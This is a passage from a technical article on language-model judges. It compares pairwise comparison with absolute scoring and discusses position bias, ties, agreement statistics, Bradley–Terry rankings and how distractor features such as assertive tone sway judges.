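# Pairwise comparison by language-model judges: custom criteria, reference answers and written feedback

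## How a language model judges one response or two

A language model is a program that writes a response to an instruction. A judge is a language model that evaluates responses written by other models or by people. Developers use judges to rank models, pick the best of several drafts and produce preference data for training new models. People can do these tasks too, but human grading is slow and expensive.

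A program can check some responses without a judge, for example by comparing the answer to a sum with the right number or running code against tests. But an open-ended instruction, such as a request to explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue, has no single right response. ROUGE and BLEU, two older metrics, measure how far the words of a response overlap with those of a reference text, so a clear explanation about light "bouncing" will score badly against a reference that talks about wavelengths. *Prometheus 2* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024), a paper on an open judge model, also criticises such metrics for giving low scores to good responses that differ from the reference. Matching is even harder for longer work. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that two data analyses can both reach sound conclusions yet differ widely in clarity, charts and practical use.

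The practice took its present form in 2023 with *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues. They had noticed that users strongly preferred chatbots trained on human feedback to the raw models underneath, even though the two scored almost the same on the standard tests of the day. To collect human preferences, they built MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions in eight categories from roleplay to maths, each with a follow-up, and Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. They then gave OpenAI's GPT-4 pairs of answers that people had also judged, and found that it agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another. Other groups were trying the same thing, but by the team's account nobody had yet studied it systematically. The team called it "LLM-as-a-judge", and the name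 is still used.

### Two protocols

In absolute scoring the judge sees one response and gives it a number. In pairwise comparison it sees two responses to the same instruction and names the better one. As functions, with the optional inputs in italics:

- Absolute scoring: (instruction, response, *reference answer*, *criterion*) → score
- Pairwise comparison: (instruction, response A, response B, *reference answer*, *criterion*) → verdict

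In absolute scoring, the judge usually gives a whole number from 1 to 5 or from 1 to 10. In pairwise comparison, it chooses A or B or, if the prompt allows it, a tie. A reference answer is an example of a good answer that the judge can compare the responses with, and a criterion is the quality it judges. In absolute scoring, the criterion often comes as a score rubric, which describes the quality and what earns each number. Pairwise comparison needs only the description of the quality.

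The optional inputs are extra text in the prompt, so the same judge can run with or without them. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested three small Qwen models both ways in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*. The simplest prompt contained only the instruction and the two responses. Another version added a reference answer written by a stronger model, and another added a short rubric. Many prompts also ask the judge to write something before it gives a result. The 2023 pairwise prompt told GPT-4 to compare the two answers in a short explanation before giving its verdict.

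A judge might be given two responses to the instruction "Explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue". Response A reads: "Sunlight is a mixture of wavelengths. Molecules in the air scatter short wavelengths more than long ones, so blue light, at about 450 nanometres, scatters over four times as strongly as red light at 650, and it reaches your eyes from every part of the sky." Response B reads: "Sunlight looks white, but it is really all the colours of the rainbow mixed together. When it hits the air, the blue bit bounces around the most. So wherever you look up, some blue is bouncing towards you."

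If the criterion is accuracy, A is better, because it gives the mechanism and the size of the effect, while B contains a small error (violet light scatters even more than blue). If the criterion is suitability for a ten-year-old, B is better, because few children of that age know what a nanometre is. A judge that picks A for accuracy and B for suitability is right both times. Absolute scores also depend on the criterion. A might earn 5 for accuracy and 2 for suitability, while B might earn 3 for accuracy and 5 for suitability.

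Without a criterion, the judge has to decide how to weigh exactness against ease of reading. The 2023 prompt left roughly that decision to the judge, since it listed helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail but asked for one overall verdict. Human graders sometimes get a narrower question. For CLEAR, a collection of school texts, teachers compared two passages and picked the one that students would find easier to understand, so they could ignore which was more exact. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) uses CLEAR to test judges.

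### Position bias and the order swap

A pairwise prompt has to put one response first, and the order can affect the verdict. Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 two lists of tips on business etiquette in Japan, with a prompt that explicitly told it to avoid position bias. GPT-4 chose the first list, calling it more detailed. When they swapped the lists, GPT-4 chose the other one, which now came first, and gave the same reason.

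The usual check is the order swap, which means asking the judge twice with the responses in opposite order. Suppose the criterion is accuracy and the judge picks the wavelength explanation when it comes first, as response A. In the second run that explanation is response B, so a consistent judge should answer B. A judge that answers A both times has chosen by position, so its answers can't be used to compare the two responses. A tie in the first run should also be a tie in the second. The eight judges in *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising inside chatbot replies, gave inconsistent verdicts in 31.4% of cases on average.

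What to do with an inconsistent pair of verdicts is a matter of choice:

- Zheng and colleagues declared a winner only if it won in both orders, and otherwise recorded a tie.
- They also mention a cheaper method, which is to ask once and assign the positions at random. Over many comparisons the bias then averages out, though any single verdict may still owe something to position.
- Han, Cho and Bak (2026), in *MindTailor*, a study of emotional-support replies, ran each comparison three times in each order.

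### How to test a judge

Researchers most often test a judge by having it and people compare the same pairs, then counting how often they pick the same response. For absolute scoring, they usually measure the correlation between the judge's scores and human scores, where 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means no relation. These correlations can be modest even for recent models. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, compared judges with human helpfulness ratings of 300 responses and found rank correlations of 0.43 to 0.44 for general-purpose language models, and of up to 0.50 for models built only to make decisions.

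Both tests treat human opinion as the standard, but people may be wrong on hard questions. They may favour the longer or more plausible answer because they cannot check the proof. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) therefore built *JudgeBench*, which tests judges against answers that a program can verify. They had GPT-4o (a later OpenAI model) answer difficult questions with known answers several times each, and kept the questions it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. This gave 350 pairs of one correct and one incorrect response in a similar style, so the judge could not rely on stylistic differences between models. They ran each pair in both orders and counted inconsistent verdicts as errors.

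In 2024, many strong models, including GPT-4o, did only slightly better than guessing on these pairs. By November 2026, Subramanian had measured 94.7% for Claude Opus 5.5 with extended reasoning and 93.1% for GPT-5.6 with reasoning. The figures are not strictly comparable, because Subramanian averaged accuracy over the two orders and did not automatically fail a judge whose verdict changed with the order, but this difference in scoring cannot explain such a large rise.

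This kind of test works only where there is a correct answer to check. It could detect a judge that picks a false statement about scattering over a true one. People, preferably those who know children of that age, should judge whether response B suits a ten-year-old.

### Ties, and how often people agree

In pairwise comparison, the judge declares a tie when it finds neither response better. In absolute scoring, a tie results whenever two responses get the same score, which happens often on a coarse scale. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports that, on 7,000 pairs judged both ways, separate scores tied 59.8% of the time and direct comparison 3.9%.

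Agreement figures are hard to interpret because they depend on how ties are counted. On the first-turn questions of MT-Bench, GPT-4 and a human grader agreed 66% of the time, and two human graders agreed 63% of the time. These figures include ties and count GPT-4's inconsistent verdicts as ties. With three possible outcomes, chance would give 33%. Excluding ties from the same data removes 484 of the 1,343 votes in the comparison of GPT-4 with humans. Agreement then rises to 85% for GPT-4 and a human and 81% for two humans, against 50% by chance.

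People call ties mostly when the two responses are closely matched, so ties are not a random sample of votes. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) finds this pattern in Chatbot Arena votes and concludes that figures without ties are a best case. An alternative to leaving ties out is to count each one as half a vote for either side.

Half credit brings a problem of its own, since a judge could collect it by calling ties all the time. Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (2026), in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, deal with this by subtracting what chance would give. They award 1 for a match, ½ for a tie against a definite choice and 0 for opposite choices, and then compute

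(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The annotators called a tie on 23% of items. A judge that always answered "tie" would score 0.23 + 0.77 × ½ = 0.615 before the correction for chance agreement. Its chance agreement is also 0.615, so its corrected score is zero.

On this stricter scale, the best of the six judges scored 0.32, which is within the range for the human annotators, who each scored between 0.30 and 0.41 when measured against the other four. In 63% of the cases where two annotators disagreed, one had called a tie and the other had picked a side, so they picked opposite sides less often.

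Agreement between human annotators also varies with the task. Annotators in *ReFigBench* (2026), who compared reconstructions of scientific figures, agreed on 59.1% of the comparisons they shared. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) reports 56.0% agreement on the persuasiveness of arguments. In two large collections of human choices between chatbot responses, *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that annotators disagreed about the better response in about 39% of pairs in one and 24% in the other, after setting aside pairs where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference.

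A judge that matches people 66% of the time is not necessarily wrong the other 34% of the time, because when two careful graders disagree, no judge can agree with both. Such disagreement probably explains why agreement on MT-Bench has hardly changed. In Subramanian's sample of 313 pairs without ties, GPT-5.6 without reasoning matched the human choice 83.1% of the time, about the same as GPT-4 in 2023, although JudgeBench scores rose steeply in a shorter time.

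In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, the judge matched the human majority 72.0% of the time, while pairs of humans agreed 56.0% of the time. These figures are not directly comparable, because a majority vote is steadier than any one voter, so a single person would also tend to match the majority more often than they match another person. The paper also reports a fairer comparison, which leaves out one human and tests whether the judge agrees with the remaining ones at least as often as that human did. The judge did so in 84.1% of comparisons.

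### From verdicts to a ranking

Pairwise comparison yields a pile of verdicts, and a developer with a dozen models usually wants a list. The Bradley–Terry model turns one into the other. It gives each item i a strength θ_i and sets the probability that i beats j at

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_i − θ_j))).

A third response about the sky, response C, says that the sky is blue because it reflects the sea. If the strengths on accuracy are 1.0 for A, 0.2 for B and −1.2 for C, the gap between A and B is 0.8, so A should beat B with probability 1 / (1 + e^−0.8), or about 0.69. B should beat C about 80% of the time, and A should beat C about 90% of the time. Equal strengths give 0.5, and a gap of 0.1 gives only 0.525.

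In practice, the verdicts are known, and a computer finds the strengths that make them most probable. If A won 69 of 100 comparisons with B, the best estimate of the gap between their strengths is ln(69/31), or 0.8. Adding the same number to every strength changes no probability, so analysts fix the scale by a convention, such as making the strengths add up to zero. Sun and colleagues fitted the model to 2,038 human votes on 12 language models. They added a small penalty on extreme strengths, which keeps the estimates stable for models with few comparisons or very lopsided records.

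Not every pair has to be compared, because the model can predict how A would do against C from comparisons of A with B and B with C. This assumes that all the items can be placed on a single scale of strength. If a judge mostly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of strengths can reproduce its preferences. The strengths also apply to only one criterion. On suitability for a ten-year-old, the three responses would need new strengths, with B above A.

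## The case for comparing two responses side by side

A judge that scores responses one at a time has to apply the same scale in every call. Suppose it gives the wavelength explanation of the blue sky 4 out of 5 for accuracy and, in a separate call, gives the rainbow explanation 3. The two scores are comparable only if the judge was equally strict both times, and the second prompt contains nothing about the first. A score rubric helps, but the judge still has to decide how large an omission must be before it deducts a point. Strictness matters much less in a pairwise comparison, because a harsh judge and a lenient one can both see that the wavelength explanation is more accurate.

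Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, argues that judges are better at ordering responses than at measuring them. A gap between 0.81 and 0.86 is hard to interpret because a judge's scores may bunch near the top of the scale, drift over time or vary with irrelevant traits such as length. Sood looked at 480 responses scored by GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, and used scores from the stronger GPT-5 as the standard. GPT-4.1-nano gave exactly 0.85 to 61.0% of the responses, and its scores correlated with GPT-5's at only 0.39. But when it gave two responses different scores, GPT-5 put them in the same order 73.6% of the time. These results are a reason to trust the order of scores more than their size. They don't show that a judge does better when it sees both responses together, because GPT-4.1-nano scored each response separately.

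Seeing both responses may also help the judge notice how they differ. The rainbow explanation's claim that blue light bounces around the most looks fine by itself. But the wavelength explanation includes the rule that shorter wavelengths scatter more, so a judge who reads both has a reason to ask about violet, which has a shorter wavelength than blue.

*Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues, 2026) found a similar benefit in training. Responses to different instructions differ in topic, length and style, so a judge trained on single labelled responses can't easily learn which difference decided the label. Two responses to the same instruction that differ only on the criterion isolate that difference. For each labelled response, the researchers had a model write a close variant that deserved the opposite label. They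 then trained a small judge, Qwen3-8B, on the single responses and the pairs together. Its average F1 score, which measures how well it classifies responses, was 90.4, up from 87.9 with single responses alone. They tested it only on single responses, so a judge can apparently learn from comparisons in training and then work without them.

A comparison also answers a question many users start with when they consider replacing a model, which is how often the new one would give the better response. Sood defines this win rate as the probability that the new model's response is better, plus half the probability of a tie. A win rate of 0.63 is easy to understand even if the judge's scale has shifted. Average scores of 4.1 and 4.3 are harder to interpret, because the difference could come from a slight improvement on every instruction or a large one on a few.

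The win rate treats a narrow win and a decisive one alike, a drawback Sood accepts. It also can't serve as a safety threshold, because the better of two responses may still be unacceptable.

### A simple noise model

A small model shows how much an unstable scale could matter. Its numbers are invented.

Suppose that response A is truly better than response B by 0.5 points. In each scoring call, the judge's score is the true quality plus a random drift with a standard deviation (SD) of 0.7, and the drift in one call is independent of the drift in the other. Subtracting one score from the other combines the two drifts, so the noise in the difference has an SD of √(0.7² + 0.7²), or about 0.99. If the drift follows a bell curve, A gets the higher score with probability

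Φ(0.5 / 0.99) ≈ 0.69,

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Now suppose that the judge sees both responses in one call, and that this cuts the noise in the difference to an SD of 0.4. A then wins with probability

Φ(0.5 / 0.4) ≈ 0.89.

The noise could fall because the two responses share some of the drift. If a judge is too harsh in one call, it is harsh to both responses, and the harshness cancels. If the two errors have a correlation of ρ, the SD of the difference is 0.7 × √(2(1 − ρ)), which falls to 0.4 when ρ is about 0.84. Experiments are needed to show whether real judges come near that correlation. A comparison can also add errors, such as position bias or giving too much weight to a distractor feature that stands out in contrast. If these pushed the SD above 0.99, separate scores would be better.

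Comparing also helps most when the gap between the responses is moderate. With a true gap of 0.05, A wins 52% of the time by scoring and 55% by comparison. With a gap of 2, A wins 98% of the time by scoring and almost 100% by comparison.

A developer who prefers scores could reduce the noise by scoring each response several times and averaging the results. Six scores per response would bring the SD of the difference down to about 0.4 if the drift is random from call to call. Averaging would not correct an error that the judge makes every time it reads a response.

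The model leaves out rounding. Many judges give whole-number scores, so even a judge with no drift would give both a response worth 3.6 and one worth 4.1 a score of 4. These ties matter a great deal in the experiments.

### The same judges in both formats

In the *Prometheus 2* paper, Kim and colleagues ran the same judges on the same pairs of responses in both the scoring and side-by-side formats. People had already picked the better response in each pair. In the scoring format, the judge scored each response separately, and the team counted the judge as correct if the response people preferred got the higher score.

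The human choices came from three collections: MT-Bench, Auto-J Eval (58 instructions with many response pairs each) and HHH Alignment (221 pairs about helpfulness, harmlessness, honesty and other qualities). The table shows the percentage of cases in which the judges agreed with people, first when they scored each response separately and then when they compared two responses side by side.

| Judge | HHH Alignment | MT-Bench | Auto-J Eval |
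|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-1106 | 83.71 → 90.95 | 68.04 → 79.90 | 54.27 → 83.12 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 84.62 → 94.57 | 62.65 → 77.65 | 61.04 → 82.90 |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | 81.45 → 85.52 | 61.67 → 71.96 | 66.54 → 79.98 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 74.21 → 74.66 | 63.24 → 70.78 | 68.11 → 75.07 |

Every judge did better on every collection when it compared two responses side by side than when it scored them separately. GPT-4-1106, a version of GPT-4 from late 2023, gained almost 12 points on MT-Bench and almost 29 on Auto-J Eval. The 7B judge, a much smaller model that the team trained for both formats, gained about 7.5 points on MT-Bench, 7 on Auto-J Eval and less than half a point on HHH Alignment. On Auto-J Eval, the 7B judge beats GPT-4-1106 by 14 points when they score responses separately but loses to it by 8 when they compare them.

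Kim and colleagues take their own judges' small gaps as a sign of robustness. That seems fair, but a robust judge is not necessarily accurate, and GPT-4-1106 still compares responses more accurately than the 7B judge on all three collections. The 7B judge's scores may also have stayed spread out because its training data contained each score from 1 to 5 equally often.

### What ties do to measured accuracy

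Part of the gap comes from how the team counted ties. They marked a judge wrong whenever it gave both responses the same score from 1 to 5, even though it had not preferred the worse one. In the pairwise format the judge had to choose A or B, so it could not tie. Another judge in the test, Auto-J, agreed with people on only 46.61% of the HHH pairs when it scored responses separately, which is worse than chance. Ties probably explain this low figure, since Auto-J reached 75.57% when it compared the responses directly.

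Suppose a judge gives both responses the same score in 30% of pairs and is right on 80% of the rest. If ties count as errors, its accuracy is 0.7 × 0.8 = 56%. If each tie counts as half right, as it would if the user tossed a coin, its accuracy is 71%. A second judge that compared the responses in each pair directly, always picked one, and was right 71% of the time would look 15 points better than the first if ties counted as errors, but no better if they counted as half right.

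Real judges show effects of this size. *GenArena* (2026) reports that a small model scoring edited images put 58.3% of pairs in the right order, tied on 23.5% and got 18.2% wrong. The paper treats ties as failures, but counting half of them as correct would raise accuracy to 70%.

Even without tie rates, the *Prometheus 2* table limits how much of the gap between comparison and separate scoring ties can explain. If all of GPT-4-1106's failures on Auto-J Eval were ties, splitting them would raise its accuracy by separate scores to 54.27 + 45.73/2, or 77.1%. That is still 6 points below its accuracy by comparison, so ties cannot explain the whole gap. On MT-Bench, however, a tie rate of 24% would be enough to remove GPT-4-1106's entire advantage from comparing. Claude 3 Opus would keep a gap of at least 2 points on Auto-J Eval and HHH Alignment, but ties could explain the entire gap for the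 two Prometheus 2 judges.

The fair way to score a tie depends on what happens next. If the user has to pick one response without further review, the tie should get half credit. If a person can check the tied pairs, a tie may be more useful than a guess. In Sood's data, GPT-4.1-nano tied on 12 of 14 pairs in which a clone of the same model wrote the second response, but on only 2 of 20 in which a deliberately unhelpful model wrote it.

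Researchers score ties differently even on the same benchmark. In most of RewardBench 2, a judge must find the one correct response among four. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give half a point if the correct response shares the top score with one other, a third if it shares it with two, and a quarter if all four are equal. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) gives nothing for a tie at the top. A judge that gave every response a 7 would score 25% under the first rule and 0% under the second.

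### How large is the gap now?

Several recent studies report enough detail to compare the two protocols with ties split. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides the cleanest test, because it trained pairwise and scoring judges from the same Llama models on the same 22,000 pairs. The judges were tested on JudgeBench and on PPE Correctness, a set of about 12,700 pairs drawn from tasks with checkable answers.

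*PersEvalBench* (2026) has five judges decide which of two responses makes more appropriate use of the user's history. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, Yu (2026) asked two Gemini models to judge written descriptions of simulated spacecraft landings, whose true value the simulator supplies. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* has GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of responses to Chatbot Arena prompts and measures its judgments against stored quality ratings.

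| Study and judge | Equal scores | Accuracy by scores, ties split | Accuracy by comparison | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whitehouse and colleagues, 8B, JudgeBench | 8.0% | 61.7% | 57.3% | −4.4 |
| Whitehouse and colleagues, 8B, PPE Correctness | 9.4% | 58.5% | 58.8% | +0.3 |
| Whitehouse and colleagues, 70B, PPE Correctness | 13.7% | 71.9% | 72.6% | +0.7 |
| Whitehouse and colleagues, 70B, JudgeBench | 16.6% | 68.3% | 70.8% | +2.5 |
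| *PersEvalBench*, five judges | 35.9% | 81.0% | 89.0% | +8.0 |
| Yu, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 47% | 57.1% | 65.2% | +8.2 |
| Yu, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50% | 55.3% | 66.0% | +9.9 |
| *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, GPT-5 | 59.8% | 60.5% | 80.6% | +20.1 |

(Yu calculated the gaps on matching pairs, so they differ slightly from the difference between the two columns.)

The advantage of comparing ranges from 0 to 20 points and is larger where equal scores are more common, even though the table already gives half credit for ties. This isn't a controlled experiment, because the tasks and judges differ too much, but a simple explanation is that equal scores leave the user to guess, while a judge that sees both responses may still be able to tell them apart. GPT-5 gave equal scores to 3,662 pairs in which the standard favoured one response. When asked to compare the same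 pairs, it named a winner 97.9% of the time and was right on 78.5%. By a rough calculation, these pairs account for about 15 of the 20 points.

A finer scale doesn't necessarily prevent ties. GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values. Similarly, Yu found that Gemini 3.5 Flash gave 0 or 9 to almost half of the 2,046 descriptions. Flash ranked landings slightly more accurately than the weaker Flash-Lite but scored them slightly less accurately, because its scores bunched at the two ends.

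When two landings were almost equally good, every format was close to chance, as the noise model predicts. When one was clearly better, comparing was 10 to 15 points more accurate than scoring. Drift alone should matter less when the difference is clear, so the bunched scores probably caused this gap.

On *PersEvalBench*, the scores put 63.0% of pairs in the right order and only about 1% in the wrong order; the rest were ties. Comparing responses side by side led scoring by 8 points, and would have led by 26 if ties had counted as errors.

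The judges that Whitehouse and colleagues trained for scoring gave tied scores much less often, partly because their prompt allowed scores from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.1. Training also reduced ties, from 25.1% of the PPE Correctness pairs for the untrained 8B model to 9.4% for the trained one. With so few ties, scoring and pairwise comparison were almost equally accurate on that set. The differences on JudgeBench are larger, but the set is so small that they could easily be due to chance.

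Which format is more accurate can depend on what counts as an error. On PPE Correctness, the 8B pairwise judge was right on 59.2% of pairs when it saw the responses in a single order, while the scoring judge was right on 53.8% with ties counted as errors. If a verdict that changes with the order of the responses also counts as an error, the pairwise judge's accuracy drops to 39.1%, well below the scoring judge's.

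These judges are much weaker than the best current ones. The 70B pairwise judge scored about 71% on JudgeBench, well below Claude Opus 5.5 in Subramanian's test, so the near-tie between formats may not hold for the best judges. The RewardBench 2 results don't show whether it does, because Malik and colleagues tried both picking the best of four responses and rating each one, but published only the better result for each model.

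Evidence on newer models comes mostly from tasks without a checkable answer. *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026) tests GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on human ratings of emotional reactions to news. Pairwise comparison improved agreement with those ratings by 0 to 4 points, depending on the model and the emotion scale.

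Some strong judges can also easily separate responses by score when the flaw is plain. *RankJudge* (2026) had 21 judges score pairs of conversations in which one contained a planted flaw. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the good conversation more than 4 points higher on average, while the gap was less than 1 point for the three weakest judges. Drift of a fraction of a point could often change the order in which those three place the conversations, but would rarely change Gemini's. Ranking the judges by their scores gave a similar order to ranking them by their comparisons (a correlation of 0.81).

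Repeated scoring can close the remaining gap, as expected from the noise model. Whitehouse and colleagues averaged 32 sampled scores for each response and, for the pairwise judge, took the most common of 32 verdicts. On PPE Correctness, the 70B scoring judge rose from 65.0% to 74.8%, while the pairwise judge rose only from 72.9% to 73.7%. Much of the scoring judge's gain came from breaking ties, but about 3 points of it remain if ties in the starting figure get half credit. On a companion set of human preferences, the pairwise judge kept a small lead, 67.0% to 65.1%. Computing an average score from the judge's token probabilities also breaks ties and takes less compute than sampling 32 scores per response.

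## The case for scoring each response alone

Seeing two responses together helps a judge detect their differences, but some of these have nothing to do with the criterion. Suppose someone rewrites the rainbow explanation in a more confident tone, so that it begins "There is no doubt about it: sunlight is all the colours of the rainbow mixed together." The facts are the same, so the two versions are equally accurate. A judge that scores each version in a separate call can give both a 3, but one that must name the more accurate version may choose based on tone.

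The strongest argument for absolute scoring is that comparing two responses side by side makes differences in tone more noticeable. The argument also applies to nearly equal responses, where a large difference in tone can outweigh a small advantage in accuracy. A judge that sees one response at a time may still favour a confident tone, but it has no hesitant version beside it for contrast.

A score also shows whether the better response is any good. Response C, which says that the sky reflects the sea, would probably beat a response that says the sky is painted. A developer who saw only that verdict would not learn that C deserves 1 out of 5 for accuracy.

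### Distracted evaluation

The most direct test of the argument comes from Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* They use the term "distracted evaluation" for a judge that reacts to something outside its criterion. Let x be the instruction, y the response and p the criterion. A distractor feature f turns y into y_f without changing how well the response meets p. If R is the judge's evaluation, which can be a score or a preference, the judge is distracted when

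R(y | x, p) ≠ R(y_f | x, p), although p(y) = p(y_f).

The team had a language model rewrite responses to add one of three distractor features:

- Assertiveness: confident, authoritative phrasing.
- Prolixity: longer and more complicated wording.
- Sycophancy: flattery and excessive agreement.

The instructions for rewriting MT-Bench answers required the model to keep factual claims unchanged, even wrong ones. For example, one question asks how many people got on a bus. The correct answer is 38, but the original answer was 15, and the assertive version reads "It is indisputable that 15 people boarded the bus at the terminal."

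The experiments used two datasets. One, IFEval-TweakSet, adapts 400 prompts from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. Each prompt asks a question and sets three format rules, such as the number of paragraphs or the words to include. The criterion is whether the response follows these rules, so the team could confirm that a response and its rewritten version followed them equally well.

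MT-Bench has no such check, so the team used the judge's first choice as the baseline. The judge compared two models' answers, the team added a distractor to the losing answer, and the judge compared the pair again. The team counted a flip if the rewritten answer now won.

The four judges were open-weight models: a small and a large model from each of the Llama and Qwen families. In the pairwise format, they could choose A, B, or C for a tie. The team ran every pair in both orders and combined the probabilities that the judge gave to the three letters. In the scoring format, the judge gave each response a number from 1 to 7. The team left out GPT models, partly because GPT models had written or edited the responses, and partly because they had strong position bias and their token probabilities were unavailable.

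The table gives percentages. The flips are averages over the three distractors on MT-Bench, and the ties are for equal responses on IFEval-TweakSet.

| Judge | Flips, comparing | Flips, scoring | Ties, comparing | Ties, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.8 | 9.3 | 2.4 | 84.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.8 | 8.8 | 3.2 | 93.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 38.0 | 10.2 | 6.5 | 86.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 32.3 | 8.9 | 7.3 | 88.0 |

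Overall, about 35% of pairwise preferences flipped, compared with 9% of preferences derived from scores. The three distractors had almost the same effect on average. Preferences from larger judges flipped no less often, and the highest flip rate, 42.5%, came from the 70B Llama model with assertive rewrites.

The judges could declare a tie but almost never did, even when the responses were equal on the criterion. Small OpenAI judges showed a similar tendency in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), picking winners even though the average scores of the two responses differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10. People declare ties more often. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* reports a median tie rate of 21.1% in Chatbot Arena votes between closely matched models.

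Tripathi and colleagues also tested responses of unequal quality. They wrote one response that followed all three format rules and others that broke one, two or three of them, then made the rule-breaking responses more assertive. Before this change, the two large judges generally recognised the better response, both in pairwise comparison and when scoring each response alone. The assertive tone sharply reduced pairwise accuracy when the worse response broke one or two rules, but hardly changed accuracy by scores.

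In a last experiment, they tested whether a developer could use this weakness to climb a ranking. They ranked six models on MT-Bench with Elo ratings, a chess system that, like the Bradley–Terry model, estimates strength from wins and losses. Then they made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive. Under pairwise comparison, GPT-3.5, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B rose considerably, though their answers contained nothing new. When the judge scored each response alone, the lowest-ranked models moved less.

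The ranking by scores was hard to manipulate, but it still appeared to be wrong. It placed GPT-4 among the three lowest models, with GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-13B, although human graders in 2023 had preferred GPT-4 to the other five.

### Does a coarse scale explain the result?

A judge that gave every response a 4 would look perfect on both measures in the table, because it would never flip and would tie on every equal pair. So it matters whether the distractors left the judge's assessment unchanged or the scores were too coarse to show a change.

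Suppose a judge values the winning response at 4.8 points and the losing one at 4.4, which round to scores of 5 and 4. A distractor then raises the losing response to 5.0. That response would now win a direct comparison, which counts as a flip, but the rounded scores are 5 and 5, which counts as a tie. The distractor would have to add at least 1.1 points to flip the scores. The judge is equally biased in both formats, but the bias causes a flip only in the direct comparison.

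There is also a ceiling. If a response that follows every format rule earns a 7, a more assertive version can't earn more.

It is unclear how far this applies to the experiment. Tripathi and colleagues describe each score as an average of the numbers 1 to 7, weighted by the probability that the judge gives each number. Two different texts would almost never get exactly the same average, yet they define ties as identical scores and report them in 85–93% of cases. They presumably rounded the averages or used the most probable number, but the paper doesn't explain this.

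The test with broken rules is the best evidence that the scale could detect some differences between responses. Scores usually distinguished a response that followed every rule from one that broke a rule, both before and after the change of tone.

An earlier study, *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024), tested judges on LLMBar-Adversarial, a set of 319 pairs in which one response follows the instruction and the other looks better but doesn't. It used probability-weighted scores on this set, so rounding can't explain the outcome. For contrast, it also tested the same judges on ordinary MT-Bench pairs. The table shows accuracy in percent, first by scores and then by comparison.

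| Judge | LLMBar-Adversarial | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.35 → 36.05 | 51.55 → 60.65 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.05 → 68.03 | 61.72 → 67.20 |
| GPT-4 | 82.76 → 77.74 | 54.64 → 67.90 |
| GPT-4o | 87.77 → 85.89 | 52.29 → 69.41 |

Scoring each response alone was more accurate on the adversarial pairs, while comparison was more accurate on the ordinary ones. Whole-number scores probably widened the gap on MT-Bench by producing ties. Jeong and colleagues compare the adversarial case to a job interview in which the more fluent speaker beats the better engineer. They also read the judge's explanations for 100 wrong verdicts. In 64 of them, the judge correctly described the flaw in the response it went on to choose, but gave it too little weight. This suggests that having the judge analyse each response separately before comparing them could help.

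On the adversarial pairs, the advantage of scoring each response alone shrinks from 16 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 2 for GPT-4o. If that trend continued, the format would matter little for the best current judges, at least on pairs like these.

Scores can also hide a bias. *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, a 2026 study of speech judges, tested recordings with added silence. One judge gave the padded and original recordings identical scores 84–86% of the time, but in direct comparisons the padded one won only 6.9% of the time. The whole-number scale concealed the judge's bias against added silence. Averaging many scores to break ties might bring such biases back along with the real differences.

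### How the team read the verdicts

Coarse scores may make absolute scoring look steadier than it is. The way Tripathi and colleagues combined the two orders may also exaggerate how often comparison picks a clear winner. Suppose response X comes first and the judge gives it a probability of 0.60, response Y 0.35 and a tie 0.05. In the opposite order, Y gets 0.58, X 0.37 and a tie 0.05. The judge has favoured whichever response came first. Averaging the two orders gives X 0.485 and Y 0.465, so X wins narrowly. Under the stricter rule that Zheng and colleagues used, the pair would be a tie. If Tripathi and colleagues averaged like this, some of their winners would probably be ties under that rule.

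Reading the verdict from token probabilities also means that the judge doesn't write out its reasoning first. Tripathi and colleagues leave explanations and step-by-step reasoning to future work. Their figures therefore describe quick verdicts by open models of up to 72B parameters, most of them from 2024, and are little evidence of how well a judge would do if it checked the three format rules one by one before answering.

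Not every MT-Bench flip is an error, since a more courteous answer may be better on general quality. The team also didn't measure how many verdicts would flip after a neutral rewording. But it tested both formats on the same rewritten answers, so neither point can by itself explain why 35% of verdicts flipped in pairwise comparison and 9% when each response was scored alone.

### Newer judges

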